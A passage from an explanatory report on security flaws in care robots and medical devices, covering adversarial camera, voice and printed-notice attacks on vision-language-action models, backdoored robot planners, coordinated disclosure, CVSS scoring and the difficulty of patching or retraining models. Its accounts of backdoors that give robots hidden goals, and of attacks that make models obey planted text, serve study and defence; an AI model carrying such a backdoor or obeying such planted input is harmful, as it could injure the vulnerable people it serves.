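The arm completed 12 of 240 attempts under camera interference. Some failures were harmless, but in others the arm dropped what it was holding, collided with things or picked up the wrong object. All three would matter a great deal if the arm were helping someone eat.

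False voice commands barely affected the two π0 models. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorised which actions belong to which scene. OpenVLA-OFT, which has a component that makes it follow instructions more closely, failed every time. In simulation, the false command also cut its success to 7% on one group of tasks and to zero on the other three. A care robot has to respond when a frightened person tells it to stop, but closer attention to speech may also leave it more exposed to false commands.

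As a defence, the team mixed disturbed camera images into the models' training. Performance without interference fell by about 3%, and results under medium-strength interference generally improved, but the gains were very uneven. In one case OpenVLA went from completing no tasks to completing 66.6% of them, while in another it still completed none. The team reported these results only from simulation, and tested the models on the same six kinds of interference used in training, so a new kind might have done more damage.

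*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes another defence, which compares the camera's view with the robot's own readings of its body position. Putting a misleading pattern in front of the camera does not change the joint readings, so a mismatch between the two is a warning. The check is less informative about the rest of the room, because joint readings do not show whether there is a person in the chair.

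Researchers disagree about how practical these attacks are. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor weaknesses, finds that attacks with sound or radiated electromagnetic signals typically work only at short range and need bulky, expensive equipment. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) emphasises that the equipment is commercially available and that attackers need no specialised knowledge. Both can be true, since anyone can buy a laboratory amplifier but few could set one up unnoticed in a stranger's home. For now, the equipment's cost and short range probably protect care robots better than any software does. Attackers who can get into the home usually have easier ways to do harm.

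Sensor attacks on medical devices are older. Researchers have injected false electromagnetic signals into implantable medical devices, according to *Lightweight Detection*, a paper about cameras. *DSTAN-Med* (2026) covers a related attack, in which someone falsifies a bedside monitor's readings on their way to the hospital's computers. The false readings might hide a real alarm, or set off so many false ones that staff stop trusting the monitor. The sensor measures the patient correctly and the data change afterwards, so ordinary network security is part of the remedy. The paper's detector also filters readings by whether they are physiologically plausible. Makers of care robots have no equally convenient rule, because a living room can contain almost anything.

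Lu and colleagues did not test lidar, which Stretch 4 relies on. Burbano and colleagues mention earlier attacks that put false points into the lidar data of self-driving vehicles. It is unclear whether those attacks would work on a slow indoor robot that has cameras and other distance sensors to compare against.

### From the laboratory to the home

Sensor spoofing already happens outside laboratories, though to aircraft rather than robots. VicOne's chief executive told iThome that false GPS signals had affected more than 800 flights at several Indian airports. None of the work above reports a criminal using a backdoor, a poster or a false signal against a robot in someone's home. Azdoufal's changes to the Eiliko toy come closest, but he was a researcher and used none of these three methods to get in.

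As with tampered infusion pumps, the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. Robots running on learned models often fail without any interference. OpenVLA, for example, completed only half of its attempts on the physical arm. If someone made a robot drop a cup by putting a notice on the fridge, then took the notice down, the family would see the drop as another ordinary failure. They would have no reason to look for a notice, and the robot's files would contain no trace of an intruder.

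It is also hard to predict from a simulator what would happen in a home. The smart-glasses attacks were weaker outside the simulator, but a light-projection attack was stronger on the physical arm. Under the strongest version of that attack, π0-fast still completed 94% of one group of tasks in the simulator, but on the arm it completed none of ten. Lu and colleagues describe the two sets of results as strongly aligned, which overstates the match in this case. They had prepared the models for the physical arm with only one hour of recorded movements, which may have made them more fragile than a commercial product would be.

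At least one care robot already has a security company helping to protect its AI models from attack. iThome reports that VicOne is working with the Taiwanese company 長聯科技 on its robot 愛寶, which runs on a large language model. The robot moves through the corridors of a long-term care centre attached to a medical university, talks with patients and delivers things. The article reports no attack on 愛寶 and no test results, so readers cannot tell how well the protection works.

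### How a model flaw differs from a coding error

A coding error, such as the missing ownership check in Unitree's cloud service, is in a specific part of the code. Once an engineer corrects it, the same request should fail every time.

Model flaws are statistical, so a useful report of one has to give the failure rate, the conditions and the number of attempts. In one example from Burbano and colleagues, a driving system correctly ignored a sign and stopped for pedestrians, but obeyed a second sign that carried the same word and looked slightly different. Somebody who tried only the first sign would have declared the system safe. Ten clean runs prove very little, because a robot that fails one time in twenty will pass all ten about 60% of the time.

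Prompt injection and sensor spoofing can change a robot's behaviour without altering any of its files. Makers often check software by computing a digital fingerprint of each file and comparing it with the original's, and these fingerprints can match before, during and after such an attack. The check works better for the model's weights, because it would show that someone had swapped them after release. It would not reveal tampering during training, because the maker would have taken the original fingerprint from a model that already contained the backdoor.

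There is also no single line of code to correct. A robot's response to a sign or a shadow comes from a very large number of weights acting together, and the same weights produce its useful skills. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) encountered this problem in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, a study of lighting that disrupts vision-language-action models. The standard remedy, training the model on examples of the disruption, appeared to work, but the models had become robust to coloured light by learning to ignore colour. They would have passed a test for the original flaw, but the robot might have been unable to tell a red pill box from a blue one.

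CVE records suit these flaws badly. VicOne's chief executive told iThome that sensor flaws have almost no CVE entries and that model flaws have no comparable tracking. The gap exists because a CVE entry normally names a product and the versions that contain a specific mistake. The tendency to treat text on a poster as an order did not begin with any particular version, and every robot that uses a similar model may have it.

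The two kinds of flaw are not entirely separate, because ordinary code around a model can limit the effects of its bad decisions. The G1's designers, for example, could have denied its language model root access. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest checking a robot's plans against fixed safety rules before it acts, and a rule against using a knife on a hand is easy to write. AIREC's controller limits and smooths the movements its learned policy proposes, whatever caused them.

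Rules of this kind work best when the dangerous step can be recognised as dangerous on its own. In the *TMT* experiments, the backdoor that gave the robot a different goal used individually normal movements, such as approaching an object and opening the gripper. If a care robot brought someone the wrong bottle of tablets in the same way, a controller that checked only speed and force would not stop it.

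## How do reported flaws reach a fix?

Flaws in medical devices usually reach a fix through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, and both publish once a fix exists or an agreed deadline arrives. This method developed around coding errors. It requires identifying the company responsible, reproducing the flaw and listing the affected versions, all of which are harder with a learned model.

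### From the finder to the patient

In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the government coordinator for flaws reported in medical devices, industrial equipment and ordinary software.

1. Someone finds a flaw. It may be a university group, a security company, a hospital technician or the maker's own staff. The finder records what happens, on which version, and how to make it happen again.

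2. The finder contacts the maker. Many companies publish an address or a form for this, and since 2023 US law has required makers of internet-capable devices to plan for such reports. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, advises makers to assume that anyone who takes the trouble to report a flaw probably means well.

3. If the maker does not reply, or the finder wants help, CISA can step in. Bean (2026), in *Vulnerability Disclosure handling*, explains how the Idaho National Laboratory team that supports CISA begins. It checks whether the flaw already has a CVE or appeared in an old case, then opens a new one, and an analyst connects the finder with the maker.

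4. The maker and CISA's analysts confirm that the flaw is real and work out what it could do. They give it a severity score. A numbering authority, which is an organisation that the CVE Program has authorised for the job, assigns the CVE.

5. The maker writes a fix. Where it can, CISA leaves time for hospitals to obtain, test and install the fix before anyone publishes.

6. CISA, the maker and the finder publish together. CISA's notice, called an advisory, lists the affected versions, the score and what to do. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the agency may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to reach a maker who is unresponsive or will not set a reasonable timetable, even if there is no patch.

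7. The FDA tells the people who use the device, with separate advice for patients, clinicians and hospital IT staff. Trade bodies pass it on. The American Hospital Association did so one day after an FDA update in July 2025 (AHA (2025) is its notice to members).

Few device makers went through this process before 2017. FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision* counts 12 government advisories about medical devices from October 2013 to late December 2016, covering 37 flaws at six companies. In the next 27 months there were 51 advisories, covering 109 flaws at 24 companies. The rise followed FDA guidance, published at the end of 2016, on handling flaws in devices already on sale. The guidance may not be the only cause, because a public fight over heart implants had broken out a few months earlier.

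### What the severity score measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) combines eight judgements about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. Four describe the attack: how close the attacker must be, how complicated the attack is, whether it needs an account, and whether a user has to do something. The fifth is whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component. The last three rate the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, or roughly whether strangers can read the data, change it or stop the system working.

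The formula treats those three harms alike. In version 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the network read everything on a device but change nothing scores 7.5, and so does a flaw that lets them change everything but read nothing. Equal scores may be fair for an office computer, but on an infusion pump the first flaw exposes a patient's records and the second could alter a dose.

Coley and Chase's *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (2019) traces the problem to the scale's origins in business IT, where nobody had to consider whether a device could still do its clinical job. Coley and Chase work at MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains the CVE system, and wrote the rubric under contract to the FDA. It gives the analyst a series of questions for each judgement, such as whether a wireless attack works from more than about ten feet away. If the analyst does not know an answer,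 the rubric uses the worst case.

Under the rubric, if an analyst's answers suggest that a patient could be harmed, the maker may need a separate hazard analysis to decide whether it must report the flaw to the FDA. The score still comes from the standard formula, so a reader who sees only the score misses most of what the rubric adds. For that reason, the FDA wants the underlying answers published with the score.

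Four manufacturers tried the rubric on seven real flaws and seven invented ones. The FDA's summary gives before-and-after scores for six of the real ones. Three kept their severity category, two moved to a lower one, and one rose from 5.3 to 8.0. The team that scored that last flaw had at first considered only the effects its finder described. The rubric's questions led the team to other effects that only the manufacturer could have known about, so the score depends heavily on who does the scoring.

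The FDA also reports that separate teams at the same manufacturer, scoring the same three flaws, chose the same category every time, whereas two US government bodies had given identical answers for only about 37% of medical device flaws. Fourteen flaws is a small sample, and the evidence that the new scores were more accurate rests on the opinion of the manufacturers' own staff. Nobody could check the scores against injuries because the FDA knew of none.

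### Hospira and St. Jude Medical

Two early cases went badly because the FDA learned of the flaws from publications. On 13 May 2015 it issued an alert about Hospira's LifeCare PCA3 and PCA5, pumps that let patients give themselves pain relief. According to the FDA, both it and Hospira learned of the flaws after an independent researcher had released information about them. Eleven weeks later, Hospira did at least work with an independent researcher to confirm the remote access flaw in its Symbiq pump.

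In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in heart implants made by St. Jude Medical and in the Merlin@home transmitter, which relays an implant's data from the patient's home. MedSec took the findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm, rather than to St. Jude. Muddy Waters bet that St. Jude's shares would fall, then published the findings in August. MedSec's payment depended partly on the bet's outcome. MedSec argued that St. Jude would not have acted otherwise. St. Jude called the claims false and sued.

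The flaws were real, and the FDA issued an alert about them in January 2017. Abbott, which had just bought St. Jude, released its pacemaker update that August. In April 2018 it released an update for other implanted heart devices that also addressed batteries running down too early. For some patients, the fix arrived about twenty months after the flaws were published.

Although MedSec was right about the flaws, that does not settle whether it behaved well. People who find flaws often earn money from their work, as Laflamme did from Unitree. But a bug bounty pays them for telling the maker first, while a bet against the maker's shares pays off when the news surprises investors, and pays more when the public is frightened. The episode probably did speed up the industry's acceptance of disclosure, if only because no device maker wanted to be next.

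### Contec and the disputed backdoor

The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside monitor that displays vital signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and temperature. An anonymous researcher reported a flaw in it to CISA. Contec then sent the agency two firmware versions meant to fix it, which arrived on 9 November and 17 December 2024.

CISA's analysts investigated odd network traffic that a researcher had noticed from the Contec CMS8000 patient monitor. They found that the monitor could contact an internet address belonging to a university, download files from it and install them over its own software. It also sent patient data to the same address. The December version of the software left the network connection off at startup, but the suspicious function switched it back on. CISA published *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) on 30 January, the same day as an FDA notice, while there was still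 no working patch.

CISA thought it very unlikely that the function was a clumsy way of updating the monitor. A normal update system checks that files are genuine and records which version is installed. This function did neither, so a hospital could not know what software its monitors were running. CISA added that using a numerical address with no registered name would make a backdoor easier to deny. Its analysts saw monitors trying to reach the university but never saw the university's address respond.

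Researchers at the security company Claroty bought a monitor, took it apart and disagreed that it contained a backdoor. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* reports that Contec's manuals print the address and instruct hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring computer, so the data should stay inside the building if a hospital follows the manual. As far as the researchers could tell, an update starts only when somebody operates the monitor by hand. They concluded that Contec had made a dangerous design mistake by choosing an address that belongs to someone else on the public internet.

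Claroty's explanation fits the evidence better, since a company planting a secret channel would be unlikely to print its destination in the manual. But the code is not enough to establish what Contec's engineers intended, because a careless update function would look much the same as a backdoor disguised as one. In its February update to *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor* (2025), CISA credited Claroty with reporting another flaw of the same type, but kept the heading "backdoor" and said that the function "could serve as" one. In May 2026, US senator Cotton (2026) cited CISA's fact sheet in a letter asking for a review of Chinese-made devices cleared before 29 March 2023.

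The disagreement over intent made little difference to hospitals, since both sides wanted the monitors kept from connecting to that address. Claroty argues that intent still matters because it affects how urgently a hospital should act. A spy may already be using a backdoor, but an attacker would first have to discover an accidental exposure.

CISA scored the four Contec flaws on two versions of CVSS.

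| Flaw in the Contec monitor | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error that could let an outsider run code | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Suspected backdoor | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Similar function in the update program | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Patient data sent to an outside address | 5.9 | 8.2 |

The patient data leak is rated medium severity in one column and high in the other, although the monitor is the same. A hospital that repairs only flaws scoring 7 or more would have fixed the leak based on the high score but not the medium one.

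The FDA advised patients who needed a monitor's remote features to unplug it, stop using it and ask for another. Other patients were to disconnect it from the network and use it only at the bedside. The warning also covered the Epsimed MN-120, which is the same monitor under another label. In July, FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) announced a patch that removes the monitor's networking. The FDA told patients not to install the patch themselves because the work takes special expertise.

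Claroty took over a CMS8000 on stage at its own conference in 2022, more than two years before the FDA issued a warning. A conference talk does not include a list of affected models or advice for patients at home.

### When to publish

HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* relays CERT/CC's view that research does not support either publishing everything about a flaw immediately or keeping it secret forever. Users deserve to know about flaws in the products they depend on, but publishing a flaw without a remedy mostly helps attackers.

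The best argument for publishing a flaw early is that some makers do nothing until they have to, as Unitree's slow response to UniPwn suggests. Criminals may also have found the flaw already, in which case secrecy protects only the maker. But most people who could misuse a flaw would never have found it themselves, and a device on a ward or in someone's chest may take months to update. Frightened patients might also stop using a device that is keeping them alive.

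When to publish a flaw depends largely on whether users can protect themselves before the fix arrives. Users of the Contec monitor could unplug a cable, so CISA had a good reason to publish without a patch. Patients could do far less in March 2019, when the FDA warned of flaws in the radio link of Medtronic's implanted heart devices and advised them to keep using the devices as intended. CISA's reasons for changing a publication date include the availability of effective mitigations, the maker's responsiveness and the danger to public health.

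A care robot falls between the two. Its owner can switch it off, but a person who relies on it to get to the toilet will suffer within hours.

Makers also face growing time pressure because AI tools now find flaws in bulk. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports an average of 174 new CVEs a day early in 2026, up from 132 in 2025. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, participants described duplicate reports, false alarms and invented findings. Daniel Larson of CISA warned that overloaded suppliers may struggle to check reports within the usual disclosure period.

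The CVE Program is now testing AI companies as numbering authorities. Under its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, an AI company may assign a CVE to a flaw in another firm's product and publish the record after 72 hours, provided that the firm is not itself a numbering authority and no other authority has done so. The AI company should also warn the firm first and avoid exposing unfixed flaws where possible. A small robot maker could still have three days to respond to a report. Makers that sell in Europe also have legal reporting deadlines.

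### Who receives a report about a model?

Suppose a researcher finds that a care robot sometimes fetches the wrong item when a certain printed notice is in view. The maker bought the robot's vision-language-action model from another company and trained it further on its own recordings. A third company's language model, running on a server, interprets speech. Nobody has published such a case, but the arrangement is realistic because Hello Robot already intends its Stretch robot to host other firms' models.

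The researcher would first have to decide whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 12 channels for reporting AI flaws, run by AI companies, security coordinators and incident databases. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each accept reports only about their own systems through their forms. OpenAI has two overlapping forms. Google divides prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme. Researchers who had found flaws affecting several developers asked Longpre and colleagues where to report them, and often the answer was to fill in several different forms.

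The robot's maker is the sensible first contact because it knows how the parts fit together and can add a rule or a check around the model. But the maker may be unable to repair a model it bought, and the model's developer may never have seen the robot. If the maker keeps the report to itself, every other robot built on the same model stays exposed. Larson described a similar problem with conventional software, where AI tools now find flaws in shared components and abandoned projects that nobody clearly owns.

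A pilot that the CVE Program has run since 1 April 2026 could help. It lets a supplier add its own status to the record of a flaw in a component that it uses. The CVE Board, which oversees the programme, gave the example of Microsoft as the supplier and curl, a widely used open-source tool, as the component. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026), the reason for the pilot is that products containing the same faulty component may not be equally affected. A robot maker could use the pilot to state whether its speed limits make a flaw in its AI model harmless, but only if that flaw already has a record.

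### Proving a failure that happens sometimes

CISA's analysts easily confirmed the Contec data leak. They set up a simulated network and a fake patient, switched on the monitor and watched it start sending data. When Contec sent its supposed fix, they opened the firmware and saw that the function was still there.

After receiving the notice, the maker's engineers would have to repeat the test many times. If the robot makes the mistake on 5% of attempts, they would need 59 attempts to bring the chance of never seeing it below 5% (0.95^59 ≈ 0.049).

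Checking the repair takes longer still. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is now below 1%, the maker needs about 300 attempts without a failure, since 0.99 to the power 299 is just under 0.05. At two minutes each, that is ten hours of robot time for one notice in one room under one kind of lighting. A simulator would be faster, but Lu and colleagues found that attacks can behave very differently on a physical arm. Engineers also can't inspect the model's weights, as they could firmware, to see whether the robot would still respond to the notice.

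A small company that already receives many dubious AI-written reports will be tempted to ignore a claim that takes 59 runs to check. The person reporting the flaw can make checking easier by including the number of attempts and failures, photographs of the scene, and the robot's logs.

The maker would also have to establish which versions are affected. This can be straightforward for prompt injection in ordinary software. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, an entry for the weakness category that covers prompt injection, includes a flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. An attacker could use text to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs. The record gives exact ranges of affected versions because GitLab's engineers could fix their own product and give the fixed version a number.

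The care robot would need separate version numbers for its firmware, its weights, the developer's standing instructions and the language model on the server. The language model could change without any update to the robot. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Most of the forms in the survey have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to an open text box.

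### Scoring a printed notice

The medical rubric classes an attack through a notice on a wall as "local", its category for someone who has already logged in to the device. This is odd, because a visitor can leave a leaflet on a table without logging in to anything. The classification follows from the rubric's first two questions, which are whether the attacker can use a network or some other communication protocol, and whether the attacker must touch the device. For a notice, the answer to both is no.

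CVSS also has no field for how often an attack succeeds. It rates attack complexity as low or high, so a notice that works on one attempt in twenty could receive the same score as one that works nearly every time, even though the difference matters a great deal to the person in the armchair.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS and three other scales to 56 published attacks on language models. The scores barely differed from one attack to another, so they would be of little use for deciding which flaw to repair first. Three language models did the scoring, which the researchers then reviewed, so some of the sameness may come from the models. But scales with broader questions separated the attacks better, which suggests that the rigid categories of CVSS are also part of the cause.

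*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) kept CVSS 3.1 because existing security guidance for healthcare and cloud systems uses it. It had to borrow from version 4.0 to score prompt flooding, an attack that overwhelms a model with input. Version 4.0 describes an attack's preconditions in more detail, which may make it a better starting point for robots too.

The medical rubric's questions about patient safety would carry over to care robots more easily than its score. An analyst can ask what happens to the person if the robot brings the wrong tablets without first deciding how the notice "gained access". Coley and Chase recommend that a group do the scoring, including people who know the device's engineering, its security and how clinicians use it. For a care robot, the group would also need someone who knows what goes on in the home.

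### Can a model flaw have a CVE?

CVE policy defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that model flaws almost never meet this definition. A model fooled by a strange picture is still calculating an output from an input, as it always does. Every such model has this weakness, so a CVE for one would only repeat what is true of them all. NVIDIA would assign the CVE to the application that let the model's bad output through, because the application can be fixed.

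This classifies some robot cases well. For example, the root access that Unitree gave the G1's language model is a mistake in one product. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned in training. The planner weights that Al Nahian and colleagues tampered with would fit this exception, because they are a distinct file that buyers could identify and delete.

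The notice in the care robot's view is hard to classify. If the maker can block the mistake with a check outside the model, the missing check could be the vulnerability. If no check can tell the right tablets from the wrong ones, the hazard gets no identifier under NVIDIA's rule, and a care home with robots from three makers could not easily find out whether all three have it. NVIDIA's central point is still sound, even though it also develops AI models and benefits from a rule that puts the responsibility on applications. An identifier that applies to every model would not help a hospital decide what to replace.

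The CVE Program has been moving in the same direction. The October minutes of the CVE Board (2025) describe a draft playbook by its AI Working Group on when flaws in AI products should receive CVEs. The playbook covers prompt injection and errors in the software that loads model files. The group told the board that most problems arise in the applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. The programme has also authorised the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, to assign CVEs. TechInformed describes the scope of this role as narrow at first, though the alliance's wider aim is to secure AI agents.

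Longpre and colleagues have built FLARE-AI, a reporting form that does not depend on a CVE. It accepts anything from a conventional vulnerability to an accident, and it can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases. It has six required fields, compared with 18 to 20 on the CISA form in the survey. The form would suit a carer who has seen a robot do something alarming and cannot tell a fault from an attack. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC helped develop it. The 32 organisations that the team consulted do not include the FDA or any company that makes care robots.

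## Why are medical devices hard to patch, and are learned models harder?

Medical devices are hard to patch because the maker has to retest the device after a change, and installing the new version can interrupt a patient's care. Learned models are harder to patch because, even after a maker retrains a model until it stops showing a flaw, nobody can read the new weights and confirm that the flaw is gone.

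### What slows a patch down

A security update that breaks a program on an office computer might waste a morning, but a faulty update to an infusion pump could endanger a patient. For instance, code that checks who sent a command takes time to run, and a delay in the wrong place could hold up an alarm. In the United States, a maker also needs to file a new submission with the FDA before selling a device with a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Routine security patches usually fall below that threshold, but the maker still has to test them, and hospitals often run their own tests before installing them.

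A technician must then find the pump and wait until no patient is attached to it. Updating a whole ward at once is also risky. The FDA's current guidance for device makers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), gives the example of an attack that makes bedside monitors all restart together, leaving too few staff to watch every patient. A badly timed update would have the same effect.

Devices can also outlast support for their software, because a supplier may stop fixing an operating system long before a hospital replaces the pump that runs it. In May 2017 WannaCry, malware that locked files and demanded payment, hit hospital systems and medical devices around the world. Microsoft had patched supported versions of Windows two months earlier, but it had stopped supporting Windows XP in 2014. In 2021 the FDA warned of flaws in older versions of QNX, a BlackBerry operating system that some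 medical devices and drug factories use.

Much of a device's other software also comes from outside suppliers. The URGENT/11 flaws of 2019 were in IPnet, networking software that many makers had built into their products. The FDA noted that IPnet's original supplier might no longer support it, although some makers had a licence to keep using it. When the Log4j flaw appeared in December 2021, attackers were already exploiting it in several industries, and the FDA told device makers to check third-party components as well as their own code. This check is slow for a company without a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components inside a product. After a component's supplier writes a fix, the device maker has to build it into the product and test it before any hospital can install it.

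Sometimes the faulty component is a maintenance tool. Several manufacturers had installed the Axeda agent, which technicians used to view and operate devices over the internet. In March 2022 the FDA warned that every version of the agent was vulnerable and that an attacker could take full control of the machine running it.

Some flaws can be fixed only with new hardware. Fresenius Kabi advised hospitals to rely on CISA's temporary measures until it could replace the roughly 1,200 Agilia pumps that software could not fix. Care robots can have the same problem. Unitree said it could fix the G1's radio flaw only in its next generation of hardware. A robot's onboard computer also limits the size of the model it can run, so an older robot might not be able to run a more robust one.

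Eventually the maker stops supplying patches. Regulators call a device "legacy" when nobody can reasonably protect it against current threats, whatever its age. The FDA advises makers to plan for this and to warn users that the risk will probably grow if they keep the device. A legacy pump will keep pumping, but a robot that interprets speech on the maker's server could lose that ability when the maker switches the server off.

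### How long fixes take

The public evidence on fix times comes mostly from individual cases. Contec took eight months to get from its first attempted fix to a working patch, and Abbott released its pacemaker patch a year after MedSec's findings became public.

Makers can usually fix their own servers faster than they can update their robots. Unitree, for example, released its cloud fix for the G1 EDU weeks before the robot's firmware update.

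After a patch is released, it still takes time to reach devices on a ward or in a patient's chest. The FDA's list of alerts gives the dates of several updates but not the number of devices that received them, so it is little help in working out how long patients stayed exposed. The FDA now asks makers who postpone a repair when they will release it, whether devices sold in the meantime will get it, and how long the update will take to reach them.

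### The 2017 pacemaker update

In August 2017 about 465,000 people in the United States had a St. Jude pacemaker with the security flaws MedSec had found. BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017) reprints the FDA's notice. The agency had confirmed that an outsider with commercially available equipment could reprogram the pacemakers, and that this might drain the battery or make the device pace the heart wrongly. It knew of no patient harmed this way.

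Such an attack would have been difficult. According to CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), the attacker had to be within radio range and highly skilled, and no attack code was public. An independent security firm had checked that Abbott's new firmware worked. Any equipment trying to communicate with an updated pacemaker would need authorisation.

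Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes, while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute. The FDA published the malfunction rates from St. Jude's earlier firmware updates. Multiplying each rate by 465,000 gives the expected number of malfunctions if every patient had the update.

| Malfunction | Earlier rate | Expected among 465,000 patients |
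|---|---|---|
| Update incomplete, old firmware reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
| Loss of the patient's programmed settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |
| Loss of diagnostic data | None reported | No estimate |

In most of the roughly 870 malfunctions, the pacemaker would have worked as before but remained vulnerable. If its settings were lost, a doctor who had saved them, as the FDA advised, could restore them. The serious risk was that 14 pacemakers would have failed completely.

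That figure is uncertain because the FDA did not state how many earlier updates the rates came from. A rate of 0.003% could mean a single failure in about 33,000 updates. If so, the 95% confidence interval would run from less than one failure to almost 80 among the 465,000 patients.

No one had a comparable figure for attacks. Updating everyone would be worthwhile only if it prevented at least 14 attacks that disabled a pacemaker, assuming such an attack is as harmful as a failed update. An attack would be more harmful, because it could happen anywhere, whereas a cardiologist is in the room during an update. Even so, the FDA could not show that the update would do more good than harm for every patient.

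The balance also differed between patients. A failed update is much more dangerous for someone who needs every pulse than for someone whose heart beats adequately on its own. For patients who depended on pacing, the FDA suggested doing the update at a facility with temporary pacing and a replacement pacemaker available. The age of the implant mattered too, probably because a patient whose battery was nearly spent would soon receive a new pacemaker with the update already installed. Because cardiologists knew these facts about each patient and the FDA did not, the FDA advised doctors and patients to discuss the update at the next regular visit and decide together. Neither the FDA nor Abbott recommended replacing the implants as a precaution.

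The FDA was firmer in April 2018, when Abbott released an update for its implanted defibrillators. The agency recommended it for all eligible patients, though the timing could still depend on the patient and physician (American Hospital Association, 2018). The update also reduced the risk of the battery running down too quickly, a fault that could occur without an attack and had already led to a recall.

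### Retraining as a patch

St. Jude could calculate its failure rates from its record of earlier updates, but a company sending out its first retrained model has no such record.

If a maker learns that a printed notice can make its care robot fetch the wrong item, its engineers can record scenes that include the notice, label each with the right item, and train the model further on them. This produces a new file of weights, which the maker can send to its robots like any other patch.

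Retraining can cause a regression, a fault that an update introduces into something that used to work. Programmers limit regressions by keeping the parts of a program separate, so a change to the login code will rarely affect the motors. But a model's skills share the same weights, so a change meant for one skill can alter the others. The models that Lu and colleagues retrained lost a little of their ordinary performance this way, and those that Watanabe and colleagues retrained lost their use of colour.

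Small regressions take many trials to detect. If a robot drops a cup on 2% of attempts and retraining raises this to 3%, testers would need about 3,800 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Every other skill they tested would need more trials.

Small losses can also add up. If a maker compares each version only with the one before and accepts a drop of one percentage point each time, a skill that starts at 95% success could fall to 83% after twelve updates. In its December 2024 guidance on AI devices, the FDA therefore advised makers to compare a modified device with the original version as well as the latest one.

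A fix may also suppress a behaviour without removing it. This happened with Contec's December firmware, although CISA's analysts could find the leftover function by reading the code. A retrained model has no equivalent code to read. Training adjusts the weights until the model responds correctly to the examples, which it may do by learning to recognise those particular notices. The old behaviour could then return when the robot sees a notice in a different typeface or language. Some model backdoors survive further training on clean data. Researchers can study a model's internal activity, but cannot yet certify that a behaviour has gone.

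Models from outside suppliers make patching harder. When the supplier of a logging component fixes it, a device maker can usually swap in the new version. A robot maker that has trained a supplier's model further on its own recordings can't just swap in a repaired version. It must repeat that training and then its tests, because the extra training may undo the repair.

A maker can sometimes avoid retraining by adding a fixed rule outside the model, such as requiring the robot to match a medicine's barcode against a list before handing it over. Engineers can read and test such a rule, and add it without affecting the model's other skills. But they need to know in advance what a wrong action looks like, which is easier with tablets than with most housework.

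### What 3,000 clean trials can prove

Suppose the retrained robot completes *n* trials without a mistake. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, the testers need this chance to be 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the result is 2.9957 ÷ 0.0010005, or about 2,995 trials. A common shortcut, dividing three by the failure rate, gives 3,000. The table assumes two minutes per trial.

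| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Robot time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 33,000 (the pacemaker rate for complete failure) | About 99,000 | 137 days |

If the robot fails once, the testers need about 4,740 trials in total, with no other failures, to support the same claim of a 1 in 1,000 failure rate. Even at that rate, a robot that does fifty jobs a day would fail about once every three weeks, and a fleet of 10,000 would produce 500 failures a day. Most would be trivial, but a few might happen while the robot was holding someone.

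The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three thousand attempts in one laboratory kitchen, with the same cup and lamp, provide much less evidence than the formula suggests. They leave out conditions found in homes, such as pets, glare from windows and people who change their minds halfway through a request.

The calculation is a poor guide to the risk of attack, because an attacker does not choose scenes at random. If a model fails on one in a billion of the scenes it could meet, three thousand random trials have about a three-in-a-million chance of including such a scene. But someone who found one could recreate it whenever they liked, and the robot might fail nearly every time. Burbano and colleagues used a computer to search for signs whose wording and design would mislead a model.

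More random trials would barely help, since even three million would miss the bad scenes 99.7% of the time. The FDA makes a related distinction for conventional software. A maker may reasonably leave a defect alone in ordinary testing because it is unlikely to matter, but may have to address the same defect in security testing because someone could trigger it on purpose.

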